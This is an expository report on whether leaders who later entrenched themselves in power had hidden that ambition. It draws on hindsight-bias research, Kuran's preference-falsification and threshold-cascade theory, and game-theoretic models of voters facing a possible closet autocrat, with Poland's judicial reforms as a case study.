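# Concealed ambition in the early careers of leaders who later seized power

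## What counts as a concealed ambition for power

A concealed ambition for power is an aim of unchecked or indefinite rule that a leader already holds and hides. When someone takes office lawfully, promising reform and respect for limits, and years later has become hard to remove, observers disagree about whether he planned it. A closer look at his early career might have revealed such a plan, but not if he began to want indefinite rule only after taking office.

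Turkey is a much-debated example. The Justice and Development Party (AKP) won power in 2002 promising clean government, conservative democratic values and European Union membership, and observers abroad began to describe Turkey as a model for the Muslim world. Two decades later, the country was effectively under one-man rule, according to Hintz (2024) in *A Different “Turkish Model”*. Members of the Turkish opposition still argue over who first saw through the party's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and who could have saved the country if the world had listened. Hintz takes no position on whether Erdoğan planned his rise or power corrupted him, and instead studies how the change happened.

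Much of the argument about hidden aims concerns Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Hugo Chávez, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Erdoğan, who was mayor of Istanbul in the 1990s, came to national office through elections and has governed Turkey since 2003, first as prime minister and since 2014 as president. Chávez led a failed military coup in 1992, then won election as president of Venezuela and served from 1999 until his death in 2013. Putin has ruled Russia since 31 December 1999, as president except from 2008 to 2012, when he was prime minister. Boris Yeltsin, his predecessor, chose him, and voters confirmed the choice in March 2000. Xi has led China since November 2012, when senior Communist Party figures chose him as general secretary without a public vote.

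### Wanting office and wanting power without limit

In this report, a concealed ambition for power is a hidden wish to hold power without a time limit, without checks, or both. The two tend to go together, because the courts, parliaments and party committees that can overrule a leader are often the same bodies that can remove him. Wanting high office is too common to be a warning sign, even when it is hidden. Nearly every politician wants it, and many deny it for a while because open ambition puts people off.

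The distinction is old. In *Report of Address Before the Young Men’s Lyceum of Springfield, Illinois* (1838), Lincoln, then a 28-year-old state legislator, told his audience that many able men would be content with "a seat in Congress, a gubernatorial or a presidential chair", but that no such place would satisfy a Caesar or a Napoleon. The man Lincoln feared wants distinction above all, and is as willing to win it by doing good as by doing harm. He turns to pulling down the republic only when there is nothing left to build. So even on Lincoln's view, the person who ends up wrecking the constitution need not have set out to wreck it.

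### Coups, takeovers and entrenchment

Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* defines a coup as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an incumbent takeover, someone already lawfully in office seizes lasting power, and nobody ousts the executive.

Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, of which 55 were military coups and 27 were what he calls executive takeovers, with Putin and Chávez among his examples. Once a democracy has survived for about two decades, Svolik estimates, the yearly risk that a coup will end it drops from about 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. He found no comparable drop for executive takeovers. An old democracy is therefore fairly safe from its army but not clearly safer from its own president than a young one, so the president's character is a reasonable concern. Bermeo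 adds that since the Cold War, classic coups have become rarer, while elected leaders have more often removed checks on their power piece by piece.

Leaders usually carry out a takeover through entrenchment, which means using an office to weaken the rules that let others remove or check its holder. Examples include abolishing a term limit and packing the court that would have ruled on that limit. Entrenchment also happens in dictatorships, where the rules may belong to a ruling party. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) covers both settings, so Xi and Chávez can appear in the same dataset. It lists 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries from 1918 to 2019.

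Other scholars define a takeover more narrowly. Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, count one only when the leader has entrenched his gains in institutions, for instance with an undemocratic new constitution or a decisive end to term limits. Goldsmith (2024) treats the self-coup, a sudden and illegal power grab by a sitting leader, as a separate category and finds 147 of them between 1950 and 2022. The definition affects both the number of cases and their timing. A self-coup has a date, but a gradual takeover may have several plausible starting points, and anyone who argues from how soon a leader "showed his hand" has to pick one.

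### Four explanations for the same outcome

In a passage in Nieman Reports' *The Pulitzer Centennial* (2016), Lyndon Johnson's biographer Robert Caro grants that power corrupts but insists that it also reveals what a person had hidden. He argues that a man seeking power has to hide whatever would make others refuse it to him, and that he can stop once he has it. The argument is persuasive, but it concerns traits rather than plans. Johnson's years in the Senate showed how brutally he could use power, yet he declined to run for another term as president in 1968.

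Ambition can also be discounted, which means that it was visible in the leader's words or deeds but the people who mattered did not take it seriously. They may have thought he was exaggerating, or that they could manage him. Concealment depends on what the leader did, while discounting is a failure of the audience. Both can happen with the same leader, who may fool the voters while his old comrades know what he wants and dismiss it.

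Acquired ambition forms only after the leader has taken office. In *The Psychologist*, David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, proposes a "hubris syndrome", a change of personality that power brings on in people who had seemed normal before. It is not an established diagnosis. Baturo's *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* argues that the chance of a career after office affects whether leaders leave. A president with poor career prospects has a reason to stay that he may never have considered as a candidate. Cleary and Öztürk describe an incumbent who does not at first intend to overturn democracy, but who feels weak, mistrusts his opponents and bends a rule to protect himself. If the opposition then tries to force him out before his term ends, he has a much stronger reason to bend more rules.

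Finally, a leader may have wanted fewer limits on his power from early on but lacked the means to remove them. An army, a constitutional court or a coalition partner could block him, and he acted once it weakened. In the meantime, he may or may not have lied about what he wanted.

These explanations lead one to expect different traces.

| Explanation | Private statements before office | Early preparations | First power grabs |
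|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed ambition | The leader tells confidants he wants lasting or unchecked rule and tells the public the opposite | Quiet steps that make sense only for someone who means to stay | Soon after he is strong enough, along lines he had worked out beforehand |
| Discounted ambition | Private and public words largely agree | He makes them in the open | Early, and much as he had announced |
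| Acquired ambition | Nothing beyond the usual wish for office | None | Later, often after a threat, a scandal or a long spell in power |
| Ambition held back by constraints | Impatience with particular limits | Few, or aimed at the body that stands in the way | Just after that body weakens, in whatever year this happens |

Private statements are the main evidence for distinguishing concealed ambition from ambition acquired later, and they are the hardest evidence to get. A leader who conceals his ambition carefully leaves none, so their absence fits both explanations about equally well. If that absence counted as a sign of concealment, no evidence could ever count against the claim, and every autocrat would appear to have been plotting since youth. A claim of concealment therefore needs a record of the leader wanting one thing in private while he promised another in public.

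The timing of a power grab is weaker evidence of concealed ambition than it seems. A leader who seizes power after a constraint falls may have waited years for the chance or noticed it that week. Even a very early grab is ambiguous. Mohamed Morsi, who won Egypt's presidency in June 2012, gave himself broad executive and legislative powers by decree within a few months, and the army removed him in July 2013. Svolik concludes that nobody will ever know whether Morsi would have allowed competitive elections at the end of his term. He may have been carrying out a plan, or reacting to enemies who did have the power to depose him. Cleary and Öztürk describe uncertainty about the executive's intentions as severe in all five countries they compare, even for people observing the leader at the time.

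### Hindsight and the ranking of evidence

Looking back makes judgment worse in one respect, because people who know that an outcome happened tend to see it as more predictable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints the classic demonstration from 1975.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel an account, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know, along with four ways it might have ended. He randomly divided them into five groups. One group got only the account. Each of the other four got the account plus a sentence presenting a different ending as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. One of the events was a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. Students who were given no ending put the chance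 of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students judged an ending more likely when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending students believed also changed which facts they thought important. The account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this detail's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Biographers do something uncomfortably similar when they go back over a dictator's youth. Fischhoff mentions that people rework the life stories of those with a psychiatric or criminal label until the label looks inevitable.

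Telling people to set aside what they know hardly helps. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who had not seen an ending. Those who knew an ending overestimated the others' foresight by 8.7 points. Knowing the outcome also distorts memory. Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, collected people's predictions before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and weeks or months later asked the same people to recall them. They remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

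Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found an effect of about the original size. Its participants gave the actual outcome a 60.7% likelihood under hindsight instructions and 49.5% under foresight instructions. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* has the most useful result for judging memoirs. Its participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the reverse of the usual bias, but their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards what had happened. So the bias may not appear in every task, but people's recollections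 of their own earlier opinions look especially unreliable.

That is the main reason to rank contemporaneous evidence, meaning records made before the outcome was known, above anything later. Private letters, diplomatic cables, diaries and recordings from the time come first. Speeches and interviews from the time come next, because they are just as early but the leader meant them for an audience. Memoirs and retrospective interviews rank well below both. A former minister who now says he spotted the autocrat twenty years ago may be sincere, but he would probably say it whether or not he had. He also has something to gain, since, as Fischhoff notes, it is flattering to believe, or to have others believe, that one knew all along. A striking remark from the leader's youth ranks lowest if it first appears in print after the takeover and there is no sign that anyone wrote it down earlier.

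An early date protects a quotation from faulty memory, but it does not prevent selective quotation. Most long careers contain a sinister sentence, so someone who searches thirty years of speeches for one will probably find it.

### Leaders who did not seize power

Researchers can test whether a sinister remark from a leader's early career means anything by looking for similar remarks from politicians who later left office on time. Even if seven in ten leaders who seized power had boasted in their twenties that they would one day rule the country, the boast would not set them apart if it were just as common among young politicians who later lost elections and accepted defeat.

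Researchers call this mistake selection on the outcome, which means studying only cases in which the thing to be explained happened. In *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, Geddes (1990) retested the arguments of three well-known and highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases she chose without regard to their outcomes, and the conclusions changed each time.

Cleary and Öztürk argue that scholars of takeovers have focused too much on Turkey and Venezuela, and have therefore overestimated the likelihood of democratic breakdown. Their comparison includes Ecuador for this reason, since democratic institutions there survived a president's attempts to weaken them. Baturo, Kenny and Balta (2024), in *Leaders’ experience and the transition from populism to dictatorship*, likewise find that populist leaders seldom become dictators. Erdoğan, Chávez, Putin and Xi are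 all among the leaders who did entrench themselves. Their early careers can help establish whether each man hid his aims, announced them or came to them late, but cannot show how often politicians with similar early careers go on to entrench themselves.

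## Preference falsification and why people hide what they want

People often hide their political wishes, and most who do are not plotting anything. Timur Kuran, a professor of economics and political science at Duke University, developed a theory of when people do this and what follows. He wanted to explain revolutions, in which many ordinary people keep quiet about a government they dislike. An ambitious politician is in a different position, so only part of the theory applies to him, and more of it applies to colleagues who have doubts about him.

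### Private and public preferences

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a person's private preference as the position he would take in a secret ballot. His public preference is the position he conveys to others. Preference falsification occurs when social pressure leads him to convey something other than what he wants. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) applies the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Kuran argues that East Europeans, by suppressing their dislike of their governments, misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

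Someone deciding what to say in public could weigh three things: whether his words will help bring about the outcome he wants, what they will do to his reputation, and what it costs him to say something he does not believe. Kuran's 1989 model leaves out the first. One citizen's stance has so little effect on who rules that he takes the outcome as given and thinks only about the other two. Kuran writes the value of a public stance as

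V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the person's private preference and y his public one, each on a scale from 0 (the government's position) to 1 (the opposition's). R is the value of his reputation, including rewards and punishments, and rises with the number of people already on the side he picks. N is the value of his integrity, which falls as the gap between x and y widens.

A simple case shows how reputation and honesty interact. Suppose a person's private preference, x, lies between 0 (the government's position) and 1 (the opposition's), and he has to side publicly with one or the other. Let A be the extra reputation he gets from siding with the government, and let his discomfort at lying equal n times the gap between his private and public preferences. He sides with the opposition only when x is greater than 1/2 + A/(2n). If A is 0.6 and n is 1, the cutoff is 0.8, so only the government's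 most determined opponents speak out. If people care half as much about honesty, so that n is 0.5, the cutoff rises to 1.1, which is above the top of the scale, and nobody speaks out. As the opposition grows, A shrinks, the cutoff falls and milder opponents join.

The integrity term separates Kuran's theory from an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people change sides as soon as it benefits them. Kuran points out that the supporters of Iran's last Shah did not all desert him at once in 1978 and 1979, and that some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. He argues that this was because those who privately liked the Shah most found it hardest to pretend otherwise.

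### How one person can decide the result

Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of opposition he needs to see before he joins it. In the 1991 article's terms, which Posner quotes in *Introduction to Activism*, a person reaches his revolutionary threshold when the external cost of joining the opposition falls below his internal cost of preference falsification.

Small differences in thresholds can produce very different results. The first and last rows below show two groups of ten people from *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026). The middle row is the first group with one number changed.

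| Thresholds of the ten people | What happens | How many end up speaking out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | The first person speaks unprompted, and each new voice is enough to bring in the next | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | The first person speaks, but everyone else needs to see at least two | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | Five speak at once, and the rest are waiting for nine | 5 |

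The first two groups differ only in the second person, who needs to see one dissenter before protesting in the first group and two in the second. If a bad encounter with an official lowered his threshold from 2 to 1, a lone protest would become a unanimous one, even though the other nine people had not changed their minds. The first and last groups have the same average threshold, 4.5, so an observer with a good estimate of average discontent still could not tell which group was about to revolt. Macy and Evtushenko discuss the sociologist Mark Granovetter's original version of this puzzle, in which changing one person's threshold determines whether a cascade reaches all of a hundred people.

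Kuran makes the same point about whole countries. He describes three situations in which nobody publicly opposes the government, so a pollster who asked people openly which side they were on would get the same answer in each. In the first, the opposition could not sustain itself at any size, so no news could start a revolution. In the second, if people came to believe that more than half of them supported the opposition, its support would settle at 80%. In the third and most fragile, a belief that just over 20% supported the opposition would raise its support to 100%. Kuran measures revolutionary potential as the size of the possible swing minus the size of the push needed to start it, which gives scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.8.

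### Does the theory describe ambitious politicians?

Kuran's model assumes that the leaders of both the government and the opposition are committed to a fixed agenda, and that only people outside the leadership falsify their preferences. As Kuran built it, the model therefore does not describe a future autocrat who poses as a moderate.

He may still resemble the people it does describe if someone stronger is threatening him. In Iran, future rulers hid what they wanted for the same reason as everybody else. Kuran writes that many clerics who became prominent after the revolution, including Ayatollah Beheshti, were restrained in their criticism of the Shah until just before he fell, and that some had served in organizations linked to his government.

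Kuran's theory is hard to apply to party leaders because it leaves out how much the speaker values the political outcome. The omission doesn't matter for an ordinary citizen, since the outcome is the same whatever he says. But a party leader's words can swing an election or reassure a general, so he has a reason to misstate his aims even if nobody would punish him for being honest. This is strategic lying, which can be explained without a theory of social pressure.

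One way to separate preference falsification from lying for gain is to ask what the politician would say if nobody could punish him but he still had to win office. He would speak freely if he had kept quiet only because the army might jail him, a court might ban his party or his own party might expel him. If he would still hide his aims, he is lying for gain. Fear of losing votes is harder to classify, since voters cannot jail a candidate but can refuse him the job. Kuran's R includes rewards as well as punishments, so his formula can cover this case. But that would make every insincere campaign promise preference falsification, so it seems better to reserve the term for cases where honesty would bring a penalty beyond losing the vote. Erdoğan's early moderation could be either preference falsification or lying for gain.

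Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, looks more like a strategist. Kuran describes him as all things to all people. The poor saw him as an egalitarian, and Marxists saw him as a democrat who would leave them free to prepare their own revolution. In public he insisted that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. Opposition leaders have reason to sound more confident than they are, because people join a movement when they think others are joining.

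Proof that a leader hid his views on religion or the economy does not prove that he hid an ambition for unchecked power, but accounts of an autocrat's "mask" often conflate the two. A politician who conceals his religious views from secular generals is falsifying a preference, but he may have no wish to rule indefinitely.

In the integrity term, Kuran assumes for simplicity that everyone values honesty equally, so the people with the most extreme aims find pretending hardest and should give themselves away first. But politicians probably differ a good deal in how much lying bothers them. Those it bothers least can keep up a pretense longest, so leaders whose aims come out early may be more honest than those who keep theirs hidden.

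### Silence among a leader's associates

Ministers, party officials and old comrades fit the theory of preference falsification much better than the leader does. They depend on him for their positions, and whoever objects first has to do it alone. When the Shah founded the Rastakhiz party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join, but accounts from after the revolution suggest that many resented having to do so. Some senior bureaucrats disapproved of the lavish celebrations for the 2,500th anniversary of the Persian monarchy, but said so only to family and close friends.

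Suppose all ten ministers in a cabinet privately doubt that the president will leave when his term ends, and their thresholds are those in the middle row of the table. One minister resigns and says why. The other nine stay, and the public concludes that the one who left was disgruntled. A year later a minor humiliation lowers the second minister's threshold, and soon all ten have spoken. To an outsider, they all seem to have begun to doubt him in the same week, though they had doubted him for a year. So warnings from a leader's circle tend to come late and together, and a lone early warning is easy to dismiss.

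Speaking out about a leader's ambition also becomes riskier as the evidence for it improves. Early in his rise he can do little to a critic, but the critic has little evidence. By the time the evidence is good, the leader may control the critic's job, his prospects in the party and the prosecutor's office. *An agent based model of centralized institutions* examines this kind of concentration, in which one actor can impose several sanctions on the same person. It argues that such concentration, combined with widespread communication technology, favors massive and rapid revelations of what people really think. Kuran found that the revolutions in France and Iran gathered force after their governments had eased repression. If a leader's colleagues behave similarly, they will talk when he is weakening or after they have left his service, when their information is of little use to anyone deciding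 whether to give him power.

Silence should be easier to break in a small circle than in a nation. Kuran weights each person by his influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, and a minister counts for much more than either. A minister's objection might change the outcome, which gives him a reason to speak that the ordinary citizen lacks. He can also sound out colleagues in private, though one of them might report the conversation. A group that foresaw this problem could collect objections under seal and release them only once an agreed number of people had signed, so nobody had to go first.

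The same reasoning applies to armies. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review essay, connects Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies* with research by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed people on both sides of coups in Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983. A soldier deciding whether to obey a plotter has to guess what the other soldiers will do, much like a minister considering resignation.

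Kuran adds a reason to distrust associates' memoirs. He notes that after a revolution, people exaggerate their part in it and claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did, and that those who served the fallen regime have an incentive to say they acted out of fear. A leader's former colleagues have the same incentive when he falls or becomes notorious abroad. If ten memoirs all describe early private doubts, the writers may all have falsified their preferences at the time, or some may be falsifying them in the memoirs.

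Leaders also suspect their associates. Kuran uses the theory to explain why revolutionary governments turn on their own supporters, as Stalin did on almost all of Lenin's closest comrades and as Iran's rulers did on thousands who had risked their lives in the demonstrations against the Shah. A leader who has seen apparent loyalty to his predecessor disappear within weeks has good reason to doubt his own supporters' loyalty. On Kuran's account, this doubt would give him a motive to purge old allies even without the long-held plan that such purges are often taken to reveal.

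### Why takeovers surprise people and then look inevitable

Kuran's 1989 article opens with evidence that almost nobody saw three great revolutions coming. In Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would die before revolution came to Russia. Three days before the Romanov dynasty fell, the British ambassador cabled home about some disorders, "but nothing serious". In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, but he was gone 16 months later. In December 1978, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

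Afterwards, scholars explained each of these revolutions as the natural result of forces that had been building for decades. Kuran attributes this partly to hindsight bias and partly to two mental shortcuts. One is to reason from whatever information comes to mind most easily, and a revolution makes some facts much more prominent than others. Marxist historians of 1917 noticed the strikes of the preceding decades, but tended to miss how much less common they were in the last decade than in the one before. The other is to assume that a big event must have a big cause, which leads historians to overlook a ruler's misjudgment or a run of coincidences.

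His theory adds a reason other than faulty reasoning. When a revolution succeeds, people stop hiding their discontent, so someone looking back has evidence that nobody had beforehand. The mistake is to assume that this evidence was visible before the revolution.

After a leader seizes power, former colleagues start to talk, old speeches circulate again, and his early career can seem to lead straight to the takeover. But a takeover also depends on how many judges, officers and party members would defend the limits on his power, and they may have been praising those limits for years without much conviction. The leader cannot know how many would defend them any better than Khomeini knew how weak the Shah was. He may test one rule, find that nobody defends it, and only then consider how far he could go. In retrospect, he would be hard to distinguish from a man who had planned the takeover from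 the start.

### Objections, and ways of measuring what people hide

Kuran concedes some force to the objection that nobody can observe a private preference, but replies that researchers collect data only once a theory gives them a reason to want it. In 1989 he pointed to promising work at Germany's Allensbach Institute on tracking the gap between private and public opinion. Governments had sometimes measured this gap themselves. In the notes to his 1991 article, Kuran mentions an official Czechoslovak bulletin of opinion research, every issue of which carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends.

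Critics can also object that the theory fits any outcome. If a country is calm, its people may be hiding their discontent, and if it erupts, their thresholds must have been low enough. Kuran's prediction that revolutions will continue to surprise the world does little to answer this objection, because it is hard to disprove. The theory does make some claims about groups that could prove false, for example that a regime's most sincere supporters desert it last. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer simulations designed to test whether Kuran's model can explain why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. Such simulations can show that his assumptions are enough to produce this pattern, but not that they hold for real people.

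Others doubt that people decide by calculating personal gain and loss. *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* draws on interviews from 1992 and 1993 with former student leaders and activists in Czechoslovakia, and finds that two models of this type have limited power to explain what happened there in 1989. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, review fifty years of attempts to solve the paradox behind all such models, which is that a purely self-interested person would let others take the risks of a revolt. Kuran's integrity term is one solution, but it doesn't explain why some people value honesty so much more than others.

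The second objection is close to fatal when the theory is applied to a single leader. A sincere moderate and someone falsifying his preferences would both be expected to give moderate speeches, so the theory can explain why a leader might have hidden his aims but cannot provide evidence that he did. That evidence has to come from records made at the time, and Kuran praises Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution for relying on them almost entirely.

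With large populations, researchers can do better with a list experiment, which lets people admit to an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Respondents are randomly assigned to see either, say, four harmless statements or the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I want the president to step down". They report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.1 on average and the second with 2.5, the difference suggests that about 40% hold the sensitive opinion. If only 10% admit to it when asked directly, about 30% are hiding it. However, anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals that they hold the sensitive opinion, and bored or suspicious respondents may miscount.

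A list experiment also needs many respondents. If individual answers typically vary by about one statement, two groups of 1,000 give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 4.5 percentage points. With two groups of ten, already a large inner circle, the standard error is about 45 points. Even a perfect list experiment would estimate only how many people in a group held an opinion, so it could not reveal what a particular politician wanted.

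## Why voters cannot tell a reformer from a hidden autocrat

Voters deciding whether to keep a reforming leader have little except his public conduct to judge him by. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models how voters can learn nothing about his intentions from that conduct, even if they oppose authoritarian rule. In the model, a government carries out a reform that could later allow it to violate the rule of law, and citizens must decide whether to replace the government before they know how it will use the reform.

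The incumbent is one of two types and, unlike the voters, knows which. A closet autocrat wants power for its own sake and passes as a sincere reformer. An ideologue wants large policy changes and needs the reform to make them, but would not use it for anything else.

### The largest reform voters will accept

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified version of the model. The incumbent is a closet autocrat with probability α. He proposes an institutional reform of size ρ, between 0 and 1, which would let him change policy by up to ρ. Voters see the proposal and either keep him or replace him with a challenger who leaves policy at 0.

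The voters' ideal policy is β, also between 0 and 1. Both types of incumbent want a policy of 1, so either would use the whole reform, and policy would end up at ρ. Voters lose (ρ − β)² because this is not the policy they wanted. If he is an autocrat they lose a further ρ², since a bigger reform gives him more power to abuse. Since they only know the probability that he is an autocrat, they multiply the second loss by α:

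Value of keeping him: −(ρ − β)² − αρ²

Value of replacing him: −β²

They keep him if the first value is at least as high as the second. Multiplying out the square and canceling β² leaves 2βρ ≥ (1 + α)ρ², so voters accept any reform up to

ρ = 2β/(1 + α)

The table applies this to voters whose ideal policy is 0.4. The last two columns compare keeping him with replacing him, in the same units as the formulas.

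| Chance that he is an autocrat | Largest reform voters accept | Voters' gain if he is sincere | Voters' loss if he is an autocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Voters who think a leader is unlikely to be an autocrat accept bigger reforms, so they lose more when they are wrong. Grillo and colleagues conclude from their model that established democracies are more vulnerable, other things equal, because their citizens seldom suspect that the system is in danger. This may help explain why Svolik found no clear decline in executive takeovers as democracies age.

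The limit also rises with β, because voters who want a lot of change have more to lose by replacing the incumbent. Grillo and colleagues write at one point that it falls as β rises, but this appears to be a slip, since they then explain that voters who want significant change tolerate more extensive reforms. *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa 2020) describes an earlier version of the full model, in which a closet autocrat's chance of re-election likewise increases with the distance between the typical voter and the challenger.

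### Why both types propose the same reform

An ideologue and an autocrat both want the largest reform they can get without losing office, because it brings policy closer to 1. The autocrat also wants the power it would give him. If voters think there is a 10% chance that the leader is an autocrat, both types propose a reform of 0.73, so voters can't tell them apart by their proposals.

Economists call this pooling, meaning that different types of people act identically, so their actions reveal nothing about their type. Voters who thought there was a 10% chance that the politician was an autocrat before they saw the proposal should still think so afterwards. In Kuran's theory of preference falsification, hiding one's wishes is psychologically stressful, but here the autocrat doesn't need to pretend, because he hides by doing what he wanted to do anyway.

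At the limit, voters are on average no better off than if they had replaced the incumbent. The best reform for them is β/(1 + α), half the limit, but the incumbent moves first and proposes one so large that they barely prefer to keep him. Voters could hold both types to a somewhat smaller reform by treating any larger proposal as proof of autocracy. In the simplified version, however, that threat works only down to a reform of 0.4. Below this, even voters certain that he was an autocrat would rather keep him than have no reform.

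Grillo and colleagues add that voters may enforce a limit strict enough to separate the two types, though it would also stop a sincere incumbent from adopting the policy voters want. Such a limit separates them only if an autocrat has something to gain by breaking it. Under the simplified payoffs, he would obey even a very tight limit, because both types prefer any reform to losing office.

Suppose a leader can gamble by ignoring the limit on reform and attempting a reform of size 1, with a one-in-five chance of staying in power against the voters' wishes. Suppose also that an ideologue gains 1 − (1 − ρ)² from a reform of size ρ, and an autocrat gains an additional 3ρ from the power it brings. If the limit is 0.2, both types obey it. If the limit is 0.15, the ideologue still obeys, because obeying gains him 0.28 and gambling gains him only 0.2 on average. The autocrat gains 0.73 by obeying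 and 0.8 on average by gambling, so he gambles and reveals his type.

Under this rule, voters who wanted a reform of 0.4 get less than half of it from a leader they had no reason to fear, and one autocrat in five still succeeds. Voters must also be willing to remove a leader for proposing a reform of 0.25, which they would have liked. Few electorates seem likely to be able to keep to such a rule.

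### Poland's courts

Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg developed the model with Poland in mind. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won an absolute majority of seats in parliament in 2015 and began to replace judges. After communism, parliament had passed laws to vet public officials for ties to the communist secret police, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck them down, and vetting barely touched the judiciary. Nalepa argues that this gave PiS a pretext for replacing judges. The party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, sent liberal judges on the tribunal into early retirement, put sympathizers in their place, and described this as finishing the removal of communists from public life.

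The Stanford Daily article *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* (2021) describes one of Nalepa's examples, a 2018 reform under President Andrzej Duda that required judges to retire at 65. In Nalepa's account, the reform removed holdovers from the communist era and made the courts more efficient, but it also allowed Duda to fill the Supreme Court with supporters. Either a sincere anti-communist or a hidden autocrat could have carried it out.

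Nalepa concluded from Polish surveys that PiS supporters were committed to the rule of law and believed the reforms were sincere. The surveys fit the model, but they do not show that this belief led people to vote for PiS. People who had already decided to vote for the party, for example because of its welfare policies, had a reason to think well of its plans for the courts. Nalepa also found that Poland's parties had moved far apart, as Svolik's rival theory would predict.

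Nalepa does not apply this account, in which voters must guess at a leader's hidden plans, to every country. In the same talk, she attributed democratic decline in the United States mainly to actions that changed voters' standards for judging an incumbent, so that conduct they would once have rejected came to seem normal.

### Experiments on how voters read intentions

Surveys alone cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from that of party loyalty, so researchers turned to experiments. Chiopris and colleagues ran one in Poland and report clear support for the model's implications. Chiopris and Nalepa (2024), in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, report a narrower result from an experiment around the country's 2019 elections. Uncertainty about an incumbent's intentions made citizens with less exposure to democratic rule more likely to re-elect one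 who was making sweeping changes.

Such a result supports the model only if the comparison is with an incumbent voters know to be an autocrat. In the model, uncertainty helps a closet autocrat and harms a sincere ideologue. With β at 0.4, voters accept a reform of up to 0.8 from a leader they know is sincere, 0.53 from one who is equally likely to be either type, and 0.4 from a known autocrat.

Mazepus (2026), in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?*, directly measured what people think reformers intend. In late 2021, Mazepus asked 1,040 Polish participants to imagine that a party had won a fair election. Some, chosen at random, were told it was a party they supported, others that it was one they opposed, and the rest were told nothing about it. They then read about four proposals, each with a respectable justification. Three would weaken a check on power, by changing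 how judges get their posts, removing the limit on presidential terms or making protests harder to organize. The fourth moved the deadline for tax returns.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how likely it was that the government had good motives, such as strengthening democracy, and bad ones, such as escaping limits on its power.

| Governing party | Good motives | Bad motives | Support for the reforms |
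|---|---|---|---|
| One they supported | 3.77 | 4.23 | 3.69 |
| Not stated | 3.41 | 4.36 | not given here |
| One they opposed | 3.27 | 4.72 | 3.04 |

Participants found the same proposals more sinister when the other party proposed them. In the model, each voter has their own α, which depends partly on party. The gap in support between the two partisan groups was largest for the change to judges' appointments (0.93 points) and smallest for the tax deadline (0.43 points).

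However, party accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how participants rated good motives, while the type of reform accounted for about 16%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because each participant saw all four reforms but only one version of the party. Even supporters of the governing party rated bad motives as more likely than good ones. But an imaginary government is easy to distrust, and only about two-thirds of participants passed all the comprehension checks. Mazepus also found that PiS voters valued checks and balances less than other parties' voters did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were committed democrats whom the party had misled.

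### When the warning comes from a rival

The people who watch a leader most closely are often the opposition, who gain if he falls, so voters who can't judge him for themselves have reason to doubt their warnings. In a 2021 model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues summarize, voters cannot see whether the incumbent is undermining democracy. The opposition has imperfect information about this and can call on voters to mobilize against him. Because the opposition takes office if voters drive him out, it is tempted to raise the alarm regardless of what it has seen.

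Suppose one incumbent in five is undermining democracy, and the opposition's information is right 90% of the time. If the opposition raises the alarm only when its information points to a power grab, 69% of its alarms are correct. If it also raises the alarm half the time when its information doesn't point to one, only 30% are correct, and voters have good reason to stay at home.

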